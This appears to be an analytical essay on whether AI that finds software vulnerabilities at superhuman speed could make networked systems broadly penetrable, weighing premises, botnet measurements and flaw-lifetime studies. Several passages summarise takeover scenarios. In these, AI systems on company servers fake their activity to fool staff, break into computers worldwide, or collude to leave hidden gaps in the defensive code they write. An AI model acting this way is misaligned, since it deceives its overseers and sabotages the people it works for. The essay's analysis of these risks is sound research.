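# Whether superhuman vulnerability discovery would make networked systems broadly penetrable

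## The argument and the terms it uses

Some mistakes in software let an outsider read private files, change records or take over the computer. Finding one has mostly been slow work for skilled people. Some writers on AI risk think this slowness is a large part of what protects the world's computers, and that an AI that found and used such mistakes far faster than people do could take control of much of what is connected to the internet. Others, including some who worry a good deal about AI, expect the same abilities to help defenders more than attackers.

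### The life of a flaw

Suppose a company called Fenwick sells a program that lets office staff reach their files from home. Thirty thousand organisations run it, each on a server that accepts messages from anyone on the internet. A Fenwick programmer writes the code that reads a user's name at login. She sets aside room for 64 characters but forgets to check that the name fits. No tester types a longer name, so the tests pass and Fenwick ships the program.

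Her omission is a vulnerability, or flaw for short, which is a mistake in code, configuration or design that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to forbid. It is specifically a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Such errors are common in C and C++, languages that leave this kind of checking to the programmer. A name longer than 64 characters runs on into the neighbouring memory and overwrites whatever the program kept there. If that was the record of which instruction comes next, the sender of the name may get to choose what the program does.

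Most overlong names would only crash the program. Turning a crash into something useful takes separate work, and the result is an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain some effect. Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that people looking for vulnerabilities often spot them easily when they have the right piece of source code in front of them, but that exploits can get very difficult. One reason is that operating systems have mitigations, protections that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. A typical mitigation shuffles the layout of memory so that an attacker does not know which addresses to target.

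Most attackers want remote code execution, the ability to run their own program on someone else's machine over a network. Even that may not give them enough access. Fenwick's login service runs under an account with few rights, so an intruder who controls it still cannot open everybody's files. To do that, the intruder needs to exploit a second flaw, perhaps in the operating system. The two exploits used in sequence are called an exploit chain.

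The missing check goes unnoticed for six years, until somebody finds it by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for crashes. A very long name is the sort of input a fuzzer tries. The same fuzzer would probably miss another mistake in the product. The page for changing a password checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the password is the visitor's own. Any employee can therefore take over the director's account, yet nothing crashes and every memory access is correct. This is a logic flaw, an error in what a program permits or checks. It fits one of the definitions of a hack in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers*: something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated.

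What happens next depends on who found the missing length check. If a criminal or an intelligence agency found it and keeps it secret, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because the maker does not yet know of it. If a researcher found it and tells Fenwick, the company's engineers add the check and publish a patch, and the flaw receives a CVE, its number in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. It is then an n-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known but still open on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

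Publishing a patch helps attackers too, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, writes that AI systems are good at working back from a patch to an exploit, and that the time an owner has for patching has therefore shrunk to "immediately". Not all of Fenwick's customers patch that quickly. Some servers update themselves overnight. A hospital waits for a weekend when it can switch the server off. A small firm whose only technician left two years ago no longer knows that it has such a server, so the flaw may stay open until the hardware fails.

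### The argument in the AI-risk literature

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hacking among the "cognitive superpowers", abilities far beyond the human level that would let an AI system gain power over the world. Holden Karnofsky retells the list in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes: research into better AI, breaking into human-built software across the world, manipulating people, making money, planning, and developing weapons. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, mentions hacking as a way to get funds, which an AI system of ordinary persuasiveness could use to pay human researchers to help it.

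Karnofsky thinks the danger would exist even without superpowers. He assumes an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and he sets aside why such systems would turn on people. Using published estimates of computing requirements, he reckons that the hardware used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. He compares these copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

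His story involves hacking at two points. AI systems running on a company's servers might find security holes there and use them to fake their activity, so that staff see useful work while the systems pursue their own plans. Later they might infiltrate computers worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. To support the claim that enough holes exist for this, he offers a "general impression", in parentheses, that they are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. He adds that this is not the topic of his piece. His conclusion does not depend on it, since the same systems might recruit human allies or build weapons instead. The claim about networks needs its own argument, which can be laid out in six premises.

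1. Flaws are plentiful. The software in wide use contains many serious vulnerabilities that nobody has yet found.
2. AI finds them at scale, in far less time and for far less money than human experts need.
3. Attackers can turn them into control of a system, despite mitigations and whatever other defences stand behind the first one.
4. One flaw reaches many machines, because so many of them run the same software. The usual word for this is monoculture.
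5. Defenders do not close the flaws first, either because they find them later or because patches arrive too slowly.
6. A shortage of known flaws is what now holds attackers back, so that a larger supply would mean more and bigger break-ins.

If all six hold, networked systems are broadly penetrable, which means roughly that one attacker could take control of a large share of them in a limited time and at a cost the attacker can afford.

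The first and fourth of the six links can partly stand in for each other, so it would be wrong to treat all six as equally strong and multiply their probabilities. Even a handful of serious flaws would be enough if each were in software that most of the world runs. If software were so varied that no flaw reached more than a few thousand machines, an attacker could compensate by finding tens of thousands of flaws, as long as each took little effort to find. The argument is in trouble only if flaws are both rare and limited in reach.

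The second premise could also fail. An attacker who discovers nothing new can wait for patches, work out what they repair, and attack systems whose owners have not installed them. Systems might then be penetrable for reasons other than superhuman discovery.

The sixth premise is about what difference AI makes. Criminals may already know of more open flaws than they ever use, because stolen passwords are easier to use or because a gang can negotiate only so many ransoms at a time. If so, new flaws change little for them. The same may not be true of an AI attacker, since a system that can find flaws may also be able to do the other work that gangs don't have enough people to do.

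The third and the fifth have no such substitute. A flaw that can only crash a machine may cause an outage but gives nobody control of it, and a flaw that every owner has patched is of no use to an attacker. Still, the third and the fifth need not hold everywhere. If half of Fenwick's customers had patched in time, fifteen thousand servers would still have been open.

### A few years of cheap hacking

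The economist Robin Hanson accepts most of these premises but draws a different conclusion. *The Coming Hackastrophe* appeared on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a few weeks after the news about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company says found vulnerabilities in all the major browsers and operating systems. Hanson argues that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but firms in a hurry to reach the market mostly did not bother. He says these firms were protected by the amount of human labour it takes to find and exploit the holes, which is the sixth premise almost word for word. He expects many AI firms to have tools that remove this protection within a year or two. For the fifth premise, he relies on security experts, who have told him that insecure systems are much easier to attack than to patch.

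He forecasts a period of perhaps a few years in which most actual software can be hacked cheaply. He expects it to end once firms have rewritten their code on more secure designs with help from AI, although he notes that little secure software exists for AI to learn from. The harm he foresees is that people will have to make do with much less software, as customers grow wary and firms cut features. He does not think anyone knows how exposed electricity, cars, traffic lights, voting and payments are.

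In the replies to the Overcoming Bias post, one reader says their firm is already preparing for the possibility that every internet-connected PC may be down for months, and is setting some machines aside offline. Another objects that Hanson overlooks what defenders can do before the code is fixed, since AI can monitor large volumes of traffic and block an intrusion before it does serious damage. A third replies that flaws are too dense for patching to matter much. If a system has a hundred exploitable parts and the defenders repair twenty, the attacker still has eighty to choose from. The second reader responds that not every bug needs a patch, since good security has layers and an attacker must get through each of them.

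That exchange is about whether to count flaws in total or by layer of defense. If a system has only one layer, with eighty exploitable flaws, fixing twenty does little because the attacker can use any of the other sixty. An attacker facing several layers needs a flaw in every one, so fixing a few in the layer with the fewest can block the whole attack.

Another reader doubts Hanson's remedy because Mythos also found vulnerabilities in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, operating systems whose developers put security first. Careful design by people may therefore not be enough. This reader predicts that if software becomes unreliable within a year, it will stay unreliable for at least five more years.

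Schneier and Chauvin take a position between alarm and comfort. Schneier expects the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities to keep rising and then fall as AI systems run out of them, but he says he does not know how high the peak will be or how quickly the decline will come. Chauvin thinks AI discovery will favour defence by making code much more secure, but that old systems and slow patching will leave people acutely exposed for a while. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier attributes the trouble to a mismatch of speeds, since people designed today's systems for a human pace of thought.

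### Armour, and what lies beneath it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the most direct case against the conclusion. In July 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI takes over the world. Buterin accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. In the discussion following Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the researcher Abram Demski wrote that Buterin goes through the tools the AI is supposed to use to win, including hacking, and finds each far from certain to work.

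Buterin wants defence to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves, which in software means writing code with far fewer vulnerabilities. He is hopeful partly because, he says, the number of bugs per thousand lines of code has fallen by orders of magnitude, though his source for the figure was a conversation with ChatGPT. He also thinks that if the strongest AI can transform industry within a few years, the second-strongest can build defences at a similar speed.

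Buterin had not changed his mind by May 2026, when AI systems had become much better at finding flaws. In a post quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he wrote that many people claim AI bug-finding will make secure code impossible, and he called his own view "much more optimistic". His main reason is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such proofs are slow to write by hand, and he expects AI to speed up the work. He would put the critical parts of a system into a small verified core and confine the rest in sandboxes, where a flaw can do less harm. According to Bankless, he thinks the combination will let developers find vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them.

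Kokotajlo concedes that defenders would have more time to build and install protections if powerful AI took longer to arrive than his scenario assumes. His objection, like Demski's, concerns who would build them. In the scenario, the best AI systems are all misaligned and work together, so they would also write the verified code and could leave out whatever protection would actually stop them. Tom Davidson, another participant, is less sure that they could do this undetected. Human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences, and they would have grounds for suspicion if the AI kept missing good ideas. The disagreement has little to do with whether secure software is possible, so someone who rejected the takeover story and worried only about human criminals with good tools could accept Buterin's view of code and ignore Demski's reply.

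Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, doubts that proofs settle the matter. He traces many disagreements about defence against a superintelligence to two habits of mind. A mathematician thinks of a system as a stack of layers, treats each layer as roughly sound, and tries to build something that is secure as long as the layers beneath it behave as described. A hacker examines the system in its most concrete form and looks for any path on which it does not behave as described. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Ruthenis applied the hacker's habit to proof itself. He considered a bargain in which a superintelligence gives people tools for checking that it will keep its word. He argued that verifying the tools mathematically would not help, because the AI would have built them to exploit bugs in the software that checks the proofs, or in people's understanding of what had been proved.

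Readers objected to the contrast. One wrote that most people care less about the absolute odds of withstanding a superintelligence than about how much a given measure improves them, and that the mathematician's methods have the better record on this question. Another thought the hacker's outlook owes some of its appeal to which security events get reported, since failed exploits give journalists no story and earn researchers nothing, and nobody writes about the systems that attackers left alone.

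## What "broadly penetrable" would mean

Karnofsky imagines AI systems that could disable or control most other people's equipment, and Hanson forecasts a few years in which most actual software is cheap to hack. Hanson's forecast could come true without anyone controlling much equipment at any one time, since it only requires that an attacker can probably break into whichever system they pick. Evidence for it may therefore do little to support Karnofsky's scenario, and the evidence is hard to sort until somebody states the conclusion more exactly.

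### Six quantities

The claim that networked systems are "broadly penetrable" can be true or false only if it includes six details: how much control one attacker can gain, over which set of systems, over what share of that set, how quickly, at what cost, and how long the attacker can keep that control. Anyone who leaves out one of these can count almost any large break-in as confirmation.

The percentage of systems that an attack can penetrate depends on which systems are counted. The flaw in Fenwick's login service exposes all thirty thousand of its customers, and so 100% of the servers that run the product, but only a tiny fraction of the world's computers. Someone who chooses which systems to count after the attack can choose them to get the percentage they want.

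The share of systems compromised is difficult to measure even afterwards. Most of the experience comes from botnets, networks of infected machines that take orders from one operator. *Botnets* (Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder, 2011), a report for ENISA, the EU's network security agency, gives the example of Torpig. Over ten days, researchers saw more than 1.2 million internet addresses in this botnet, but the malware's own identifiers pointed to only about 180,000 machines. Many connections periodically get a new address, which inflates the count, though several machines can also share one address, which deflates it. Widely reported figures put another botnet, Conficker, at seven to nine million machines, while data from the group tracking it suggested one to three million at the time of the report. Plohmann and colleagues add that big numbers attract attention and funding, which gives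 people a reason to overestimate.

An intruder's control over a machine can range from making it relay traffic, to reading its files, to running any program with an administrator's rights. If the machine operates a pump or a circuit breaker, the highest degree of control includes operating that equipment. An intruder with complete control of an office computer may still be unable to operate the machinery in the next building.

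How long an attack takes depends on when you start counting. An attacker might prepare for a year and then enter ten thousand networks in an afternoon. Any estimate of the attack's cost should include the year of preparation, but defenders who notice nothing during that year have only the afternoon to react.

The most obvious difference AI could make is to the cost of attacks. Suppose breaking quietly into a well-run company takes 10,000 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. Breaking into one company would then cost $1 million, and breaking into sixty thousand would cost $60 billion, which is more than any criminal gang has and a lot even for a government. If AI did the same work for a hundredth of the price, breaking into all sixty thousand would cost $600 million.

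The last quantity is how long the attacker keeps control before the owner notices and removes them. *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* (Monrose, 2007) distinguishes a botnet's footprint, which is all the machines it has ever infected, from its live population, which is the machines connected at one moment and able to carry out an order. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All* (Monrose, 2007) reports that footprints could exceed 100,000 machines, while live populations were normally a few thousand. One cause of the gap was the limited capacity of the servers that gave the orders, which a richer or cleverer attacker could presumably fix. The other was that infected machines kept joining and leaving. The distinction still applies to a modern attack, but the ratio may differ because these are old measurements of fairly crude botnets.

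### Three invented attacks

The table fills in the six quantities for three attacks. All the numbers are made up.

| | Home routers | Control centres | Company networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set counted | 1 billion home routers | 50 centres that run a country's power grid | 100,000 company networks |
| Share reached | 0.1% (1 million) | 6% (3, chosen in advance) | 60%, each at a different time |
| Degree of control | Sending and relaying traffic | Operating the equipment | Administrator's rights |
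| Time taken | An hour | Six months | Three years |
| Cost | $50,000 | $5 million | $600 million |
| Control held for | A day | A month | 30 days per network, on average |

The routers would attract the most attention, but they are probably the least important of the three. Their main use is to flood websites with traffic until they stop working, or to disguise where other attacks come from. This can do real damage. Krebs on Security (2026), a site that reports on computer crime, says that Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million infected devices, can help knock nearly any website offline for days. But an attacker often needs far fewer than a million machines. Plohmann and colleagues put the number taking part in most such floods in the hundreds. The report's editor, Giles Hogben, warned in ENISA's *Facing the cyber-zombies* that "Size is not everything" and that the number of infected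 machines is a poor measure of the threat by itself. Once the day is over and the owners of the million routers have their connections back, the attacker is left with nothing.

If three control centres direct most of a country's electricity, an attacker who controls them for a month can choose when to cause a blackout, or threaten one while negotiating over something else. Those three centres would barely change a count of compromised computers. A machine's importance depends on what else stops working when it does, and on whether anything can take over from it. A household with a broken router can use a phone, but a city without power has few alternatives, and its hospitals, water pumps and phone masts can run only as long as their generators and batteries last.

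The number of systems penetrated also matters, though. A government can send its best engineers to three control centres, and operators may be able to run some of the equipment by hand. If sixty thousand companies needed their networks rebuilt in the same week, there would not be enough engineers. An AI system looking for computers to run copies of itself would also gain more from penetrating more machines, provided they were powerful enough, which home routers are not.

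The company networks come closest to what people usually mean by "broadly penetrable", but the 60% is a cumulative figure over three years. An attacker who enters 60,000 networks at an even rate over that period enters about 55 a day. If each one stays open for thirty days, the attacker has access to about 1,650 at any moment, or 1.6% of all the company networks. That would be very useful to a spy or a thief, who can copy what they want from one network and move on to the next. It would be much less useful to someone who wanted to paralyse the economy, because more than 98% of companies would be working normally on any given day.

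To hold half of the networks at once, the attacker must either stay in each for about two and a half years or get into them much faster. AI might help with both. At 10,000 hours of work per network, entering all 60,000 in a month would take about 830,000 workers working without breaks. No human organisation could do this. The several hundred million copies of an AI system that Karnofsky estimates would be far more than enough, if the work can be split up that way and is not mostly waiting for somebody to log in.

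A reasonable test might be whether one attacker could gain administrator's rights in at least half of a large country's company and government networks within a month, for less than $1 billion, and hold them all at once for a week. These thresholds are arbitrary, and others, such as a quarter of the networks or a period of three months, could be used instead. All three invented attacks fail this test. The attack on the control centres fails it by a wide margin but could still be a catastrophe, so finding that networks are not broadly penetrable would be little comfort.

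### Machines behind routers

An old argument on an online forum shows what happens when people don't specify the quantities. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) reported a poll of experts on the prospects for human-level machine intelligence. A forum discussion of the poll turned to a remark by Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, that a superhuman machine would be everywhere moments after someone plugged it into the internet.

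A sceptic thought this was extreme. He argued that even the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, with all its staff and existing knowledge, surely could not put malicious software on every computer moments after the president asked. Others replied that petty criminals build big botnets without superhuman abilities, and that an AI could do its thinking beforehand, so only bandwidth would slow it down once it started. One of them estimated that an attacker who had a suitable zero-day and did not care about detection could control "most of the computers connected to the 'net" within a few minutes.

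The objection was that most computers are not directly connected to the internet. They sit behind a router, which normally discards any message from outside that no machine inside has requested. An attacker therefore cannot exploit a Windows flaw that depends on sending the computer a message if the router discards that message. The reply was that routers are computers too, so an attacker can take them over. The objector agreed, but said the attacker would need a different flaw, such as one in Cisco's software for a Cisco router, or some other way around the firewall. Without either, he said, the attacker could take over only the machines that were already exposed, many of which are already in botnets, and he refused to call these "most" computers.

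Both sides had a point, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Take a flaw in a program that 30% of machines run. Suppose that 40% of those machines have not installed the patch, that the attacker can reach 20% of them, and that the exploit works 80% of the time. The share of all machines that falls is

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0192,

or about 1.9%. This is far from "most", even though the flaw is in very popular software and the exploit is reliable.

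Suppose an attacker has a hundred such flaws, each in a different program. If every factor is independent from one flaw to the next, a machine with a 98.08% chance of surviving each attack has about a 14% chance (0.9808^100) of surviving them all. The attacker would be expected to compromise the other 86% of machines, which is why a large supply of minor flaws can look alarming.

Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that a machine out of reach of the first flaw is as likely as any other to be within reach of the second, as if every machine were randomly assigned a new position on the network before each attack. If instead the same 80% of machines sit behind a barrier that stops all hundred attacks, the remaining 20% are almost certain to be compromised by at least one attack, but none of the 80% are.

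| Number of flaws | Machines that fall if every factor is independent | Machines that fall if the same 80% are always out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 86% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 20% |

When all the attacks face the same barrier, that barrier limits what they can achieve, and finding more flaws of the same sort does not raise the limit. In the right-hand column, the attacker gains almost nothing by going from a hundred flaws to a thousand. Knowing how many flaws an AI system has found is therefore little help in estimating how many machines it could take over, unless we also know what protects those machines.

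Routers are one such barrier. Prompt patching can be another, because owners who install one patch promptly probably install the others promptly too. If the same 60% of machines were always patched in time, and patching was unrelated to whether a machine was reachable, the ceiling would drop from 20% to 8%. Zero-days would raise it back to 20%, but they would not get the attacker past the routers.

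A flaw in the barrier itself does raise the ceiling. If half of the shielded machines sit behind one make of router and the attacker finds a way through it, the reachable share rises from 20% to 60%. The attacker can then use the same hundred flaws to take about 60% of all machines instead of 20%. Another nine hundred flaws of the earlier kind could not have done this. This is why "routers are computers too" was a good reply, although the attacker still has to break each make of router separately.

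An attacker may also be able to get around the barrier. Machines behind a router still request web pages and software updates, and the router lets the responses in, so several people in the forum discussion suggested attacking the sources of those pages and updates. According to Krebs on Security, the Kimwolf botnet instead reached devices behind home routers through residential proxy services, which relay their customers' traffic through other people's home connections. Later in January 2026, Krebs on Security reported that the botnet was also surprisingly common in government and corporate networks. So being behind a router does not make the 80% in the example permanently safe. Still, Kimwolf's two million devices are a very small part of the billions online, and having an infected device on a company's network is not the same as controlling the company.

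By the same arithmetic, an attacker who wants any million machines has a much easier task than one who wants three specific ones. With a billion machines to try, the single flaw that works on 1.9% of them yields about 19 million, so the attacker can ignore the difficult ones. Against three named control centres, a hundred flaws would get the attacker into all three about 63% of the time if every attempt were independent. If the centres are behind the shared barrier, as they should be, the chance is zero with a hundred flaws or a thousand until the attacker finds a way past it.

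The forum's sceptics granted that the NSA could probably get into any particular machine, but denied that an AI could get into all of them in moments. An intelligence agency can spend months on one target and send people to the building if the network is too difficult. Criminals with botnets reach millions of machines by taking whichever ones are easiest. For the takeover story to work, an attacker would have to break into difficult targets as an agency can, but on the scale of a botnet.

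## Whether serious flaws run out

The calculations above started from the assumption that the attacker had a hundred or a thousand flaws. Whether real attackers can keep finding that many depends on how many remain, and nobody can count undiscovered flaws. The usual evidence for a large supply is that serious flaws keep turning up in old code that anyone could have read.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption. For about two years it had let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. Shellshock followed five months later. This flaw in the command interpreter Bash was about 25 years old and let attackers run commands on some web servers. In January 2021 the security firm Qualys disclosed a flaw in sudo, a program that lets Linux users run commands with an administrator's rights. The flaw was nearly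 ten years old and let any user of an affected machine take full control of it. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an outsider crash a machine, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to handle video.

### How long flaws survive

Most of these became famous partly because they were so old, which makes them a poor sample. Vulnerabilities in larger samples lasted for less time, but still for years. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used the change records of 11 open-source projects to estimate when programmers had introduced and repaired each of 5,914 catalogued vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code on which Google builds its Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, so Heartbleed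 lasted less time than the average OpenSSL vulnerability.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which a fifteen-year-old flaw is as likely to be found in the coming year as a one-year-old flaw. With an average lifetime of four years, the share lasting at least twenty years would be e^(−20/4), or 0.7%, which is about forty of the 5,914 flaws. That figure is rough because the fit is approximate and pools very different projects. Still, a sample this large should contain a few twenty-year-old flaws, and their existence doesn't mean that people had neglected the code.

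Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, similarly measured how long bugs lasted in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The 125,183 bugs had lasted 2.1 years on average, and the oldest had lasted 20.7 years. The median was only 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, so a minority of very old bugs pulls the average up. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* points out that not all of these bugs are vulnerabilities. In a second post, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (2026), Qu reports that race conditions, errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations, lasted more than twice as long as other types. The flaws still in the kernel may therefore be harder to find than those already fixed.

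One of her results makes bug-finding in recent years look faster than it is. According to FAUN.dev, developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year. But the data contain only bugs that somebody has already found, so they leave out any bug from 2022 that will take ten years to find.

The best early evidence that flaws do run out comes from OpenBSD, whose developers had already done an extensive security audit by 1998. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed it for seven and a half years from that point and looked separately at flaws that were in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Half of the reported flaws had taken at least 2.6 years to surface. They tried seven statistical models, and the one that fitted acceptably put the share of old flaws found by the end at 67.6%, which would leave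 about a third still in the code. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found must have been there for most of the study, and nobody reported it.

A fall from 58 to 28 could mean that fewer flaws were left or that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter say that they would need to adjust for the searchers' effort and skill, which vulnerability reports do not record. The concern is real, because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the number of people committing security fixes moved in proportion to the number of fixes. However, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. The improvement seems to come more from fixing old mistakes than from developers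 making fewer new ones.

If a flaw survives for 27 years, the searches made in that time weren't good enough to find it. Its age is much weaker evidence of how many other flaws there are, although the lifetimes of reported flaws can be used to estimate a minimum. Suppose people report 100 flaws a year in some program, and each had been there for four years on average. If those numbers hold steady, the program contains about 400 such flaws at any moment (100 × 4, by Little's law from queueing theory). This estimate leaves out every flaw that people searching at the usual pace would never have found. There could be ten or ten thousand of those without any change in the lifetimes of the reported flaws.

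### Sparse or dense

The security expert Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense, as Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) recount in *Vulnerability Abundance*. If they are sparse, each repair removes a meaningful part of what an attacker can use, but if they are dense, repairing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security" because the attacker moves on to the next. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for somebody to corner the world market in them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so clearing out the easy ones would still help a lot.

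The early data seemed to favour the view that flaws are dense. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. Of the four operating systems he studied, three showed no convincing decline, and he saw other possible explanations for the decline in the fourth. A very large supply of flaws would produce a nearly constant rate. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people remove ten a year, 950 are left after five years, and the yearly count would not noticeably change. But a shrinking supply could also produce a constant rate if the number of people searching grew each year. Ozment and Schechter also objected that Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. They dated each flaw themselves and found that the rate of discovery did decline.

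Spring (2023) tries to settle the question by theory in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*. The paper starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Spring argues that no procedure can list every insecure state of every program, because such a procedure would also answer Turing's question.

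Unlike Turing's imaginary computer, real computers have limited memory. Spring concedes that a program running in isolation therefore has a finite number of possible states, but he thinks this makes no practical difference. A program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has so many possible states that writing down the number would take more than eight billion digits, whereas cryptographers consider it hopeless to search through a 78-digit number of possibilities. Connecting the program to a network makes the problem worse, because there is no limit to the input it might receive. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are in practice unlimited.

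This claim is stronger than the argument supports. A program with a huge number of states need not have many flaws. One that only copies its input to the screen can have as many states as its memory permits and no flaws. People also don't have to check the states one by one, because a proof can cover all of them together, just as a line of algebra can cover every even number. Turing's result rules out a method that works on all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program.

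Spring accepts that such proofs work well against particular kinds of flaw. But he argues that they don't rule out a bad design that was implemented faithfully, and that they cover only the rules somebody thought to write down. The second point seems strong to me.

 

A program has no definite set of flaws until someone has set the rules for what it may do. For example, configuring a name server to answer queries from anyone on the internet is a flaw at an organisation that forbids this, but not at one that allows it.

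Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos offer a program with infinitely many flaws. Their "Vulnerability Factory" is 622 lines of C with eleven deliberate vulnerabilities. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more, which differ from all the earlier ones in details such as buffer size. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, and k has no upper limit. Each vulnerability would qualify for its own CVE under the catalogue's counting rules. They reason that because one program can have infinitely many vulnerabilities, software as a whole does too.

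Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that they have merely built a factory for flaws, and answer that an existence proof doesn't depend on how the flaws got there. That is logically fair, but it doesn't settle whether serious flaws run out in practice. The factory's flaws multiply because it keeps adding code, and a programmer could stop it by deleting the part that does so. Fenwick's login service doesn't keep adding code to itself. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos grant that their result does not give any individual program infinitely many flaws, and that people might find and patch every flaw in a well-engineered product.

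In *The zero-days are numbered*, published with a release that fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos, Mozilla says of Firefox that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. One reason it gives is that Firefox consists of modules designed for people to reason about, which limits how complicated a flaw can get. The other is that Mythos had found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. If machines can find everything that people can, an attacker gains little by spending months of expert work on a single flaw.

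The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a search that finds only flaws people can understand may have missed the others, and Mozilla has an obvious interest in the hopeful reading. Mozilla qualifies its first reason in a footnote, saying that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and flaws may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Its claim that flaws are finite therefore applies only to Firefox as people have written it so far.

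A finite number of flaws can still be very large. Spring ends his theoretical discussion by asking whether defenders can make the next flaw cost more to find than it is worth to an attacker, which is probably the more useful question. The supply can run out in that economic sense even if thousands of flaws remain.

### What the attacker gets to keep

An attacker's stock of zero-days consists of the flaws the attacker has found minus those the defender has found too. Let a program have N flaws, and let the attacker find a share a of them and the defender a share d. If the two searches are independent, the defender will also have found a share d of the attacker's finds, so the attacker keeps

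N × a × (1 − d).

The table applies this to a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides search equally well.

| Share each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender has found these too | Attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | 980.1 | 9.9 |

When both sides improve from finding 2% of flaws to finding 50%, the attacker's stock of flaws that the defender has missed grows more than twelvefold. If both keep improving equally, the stock then shrinks. The same reasoning applies when the two sides find different shares. If the attacker's share, a, and the defender's share, d, each rise by one percentage point, the attacker gains about N(1 − d)/100 flaws that the defender has missed and loses about N × a/100 that the defender now finds. The stock therefore grows as long as a + d is less than 1. A defender who already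 finds 95% benefits from matched progress even if the attacker finds only 10%.

An attacker may need only one good flaw, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. Both sides would have to find about 99.9% of the flaws to bring the expected stock below one.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached the same general result in 2019. According to Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers while total investment is low and defenders once it is high. This follows from assuming that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed and that a fixed system has a finite number of flaws. The pattern doesn't hold for all conflict. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the effect of investment varied a great deal across the several military settings Garfinkel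 and Dafoe examined, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. The outlook is more hopeful for software because a repaired flaw stays repaired, at least on machines that receive the patch.

Chauvin thinks AI is now carrying software over the hump. In the past, finding flaws took so much skilled labour that each side examined only a small part of the code, and the two seldom found the same flaws. He calls this "sparse sampling". Fuzzing did not change this much, because setting it up for each program also takes a lot of work, and many important projects have fuzzed only a little of their code. AI systems can read nearly all of the code, which moves both sides towards "dense sampling". He guesses that Mythos, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, and infers that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did.

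His reasons are that nobody had ever searched most of that code for flaws, and that severe flaws tend to be superficial. He allows for exceptions, such as weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and the race conditions that lasted so long in Qu's data. He calls the figure his best guess and asks other specialists for theirs.

If Chauvin is right, defenders might find 75% of the 1,000 flaws. Attackers with an equally good system, searching independently, would be left with 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 188 flaws that defenders had missed. That is over nine times as many as when both sides found 2%. If attackers still found only 2%, they would be left with five. So Chauvin's estimate alone isn't enough to determine whether defenders are better off than before. That also depends on how long attackers go without a comparable system and how independent the two searches are.

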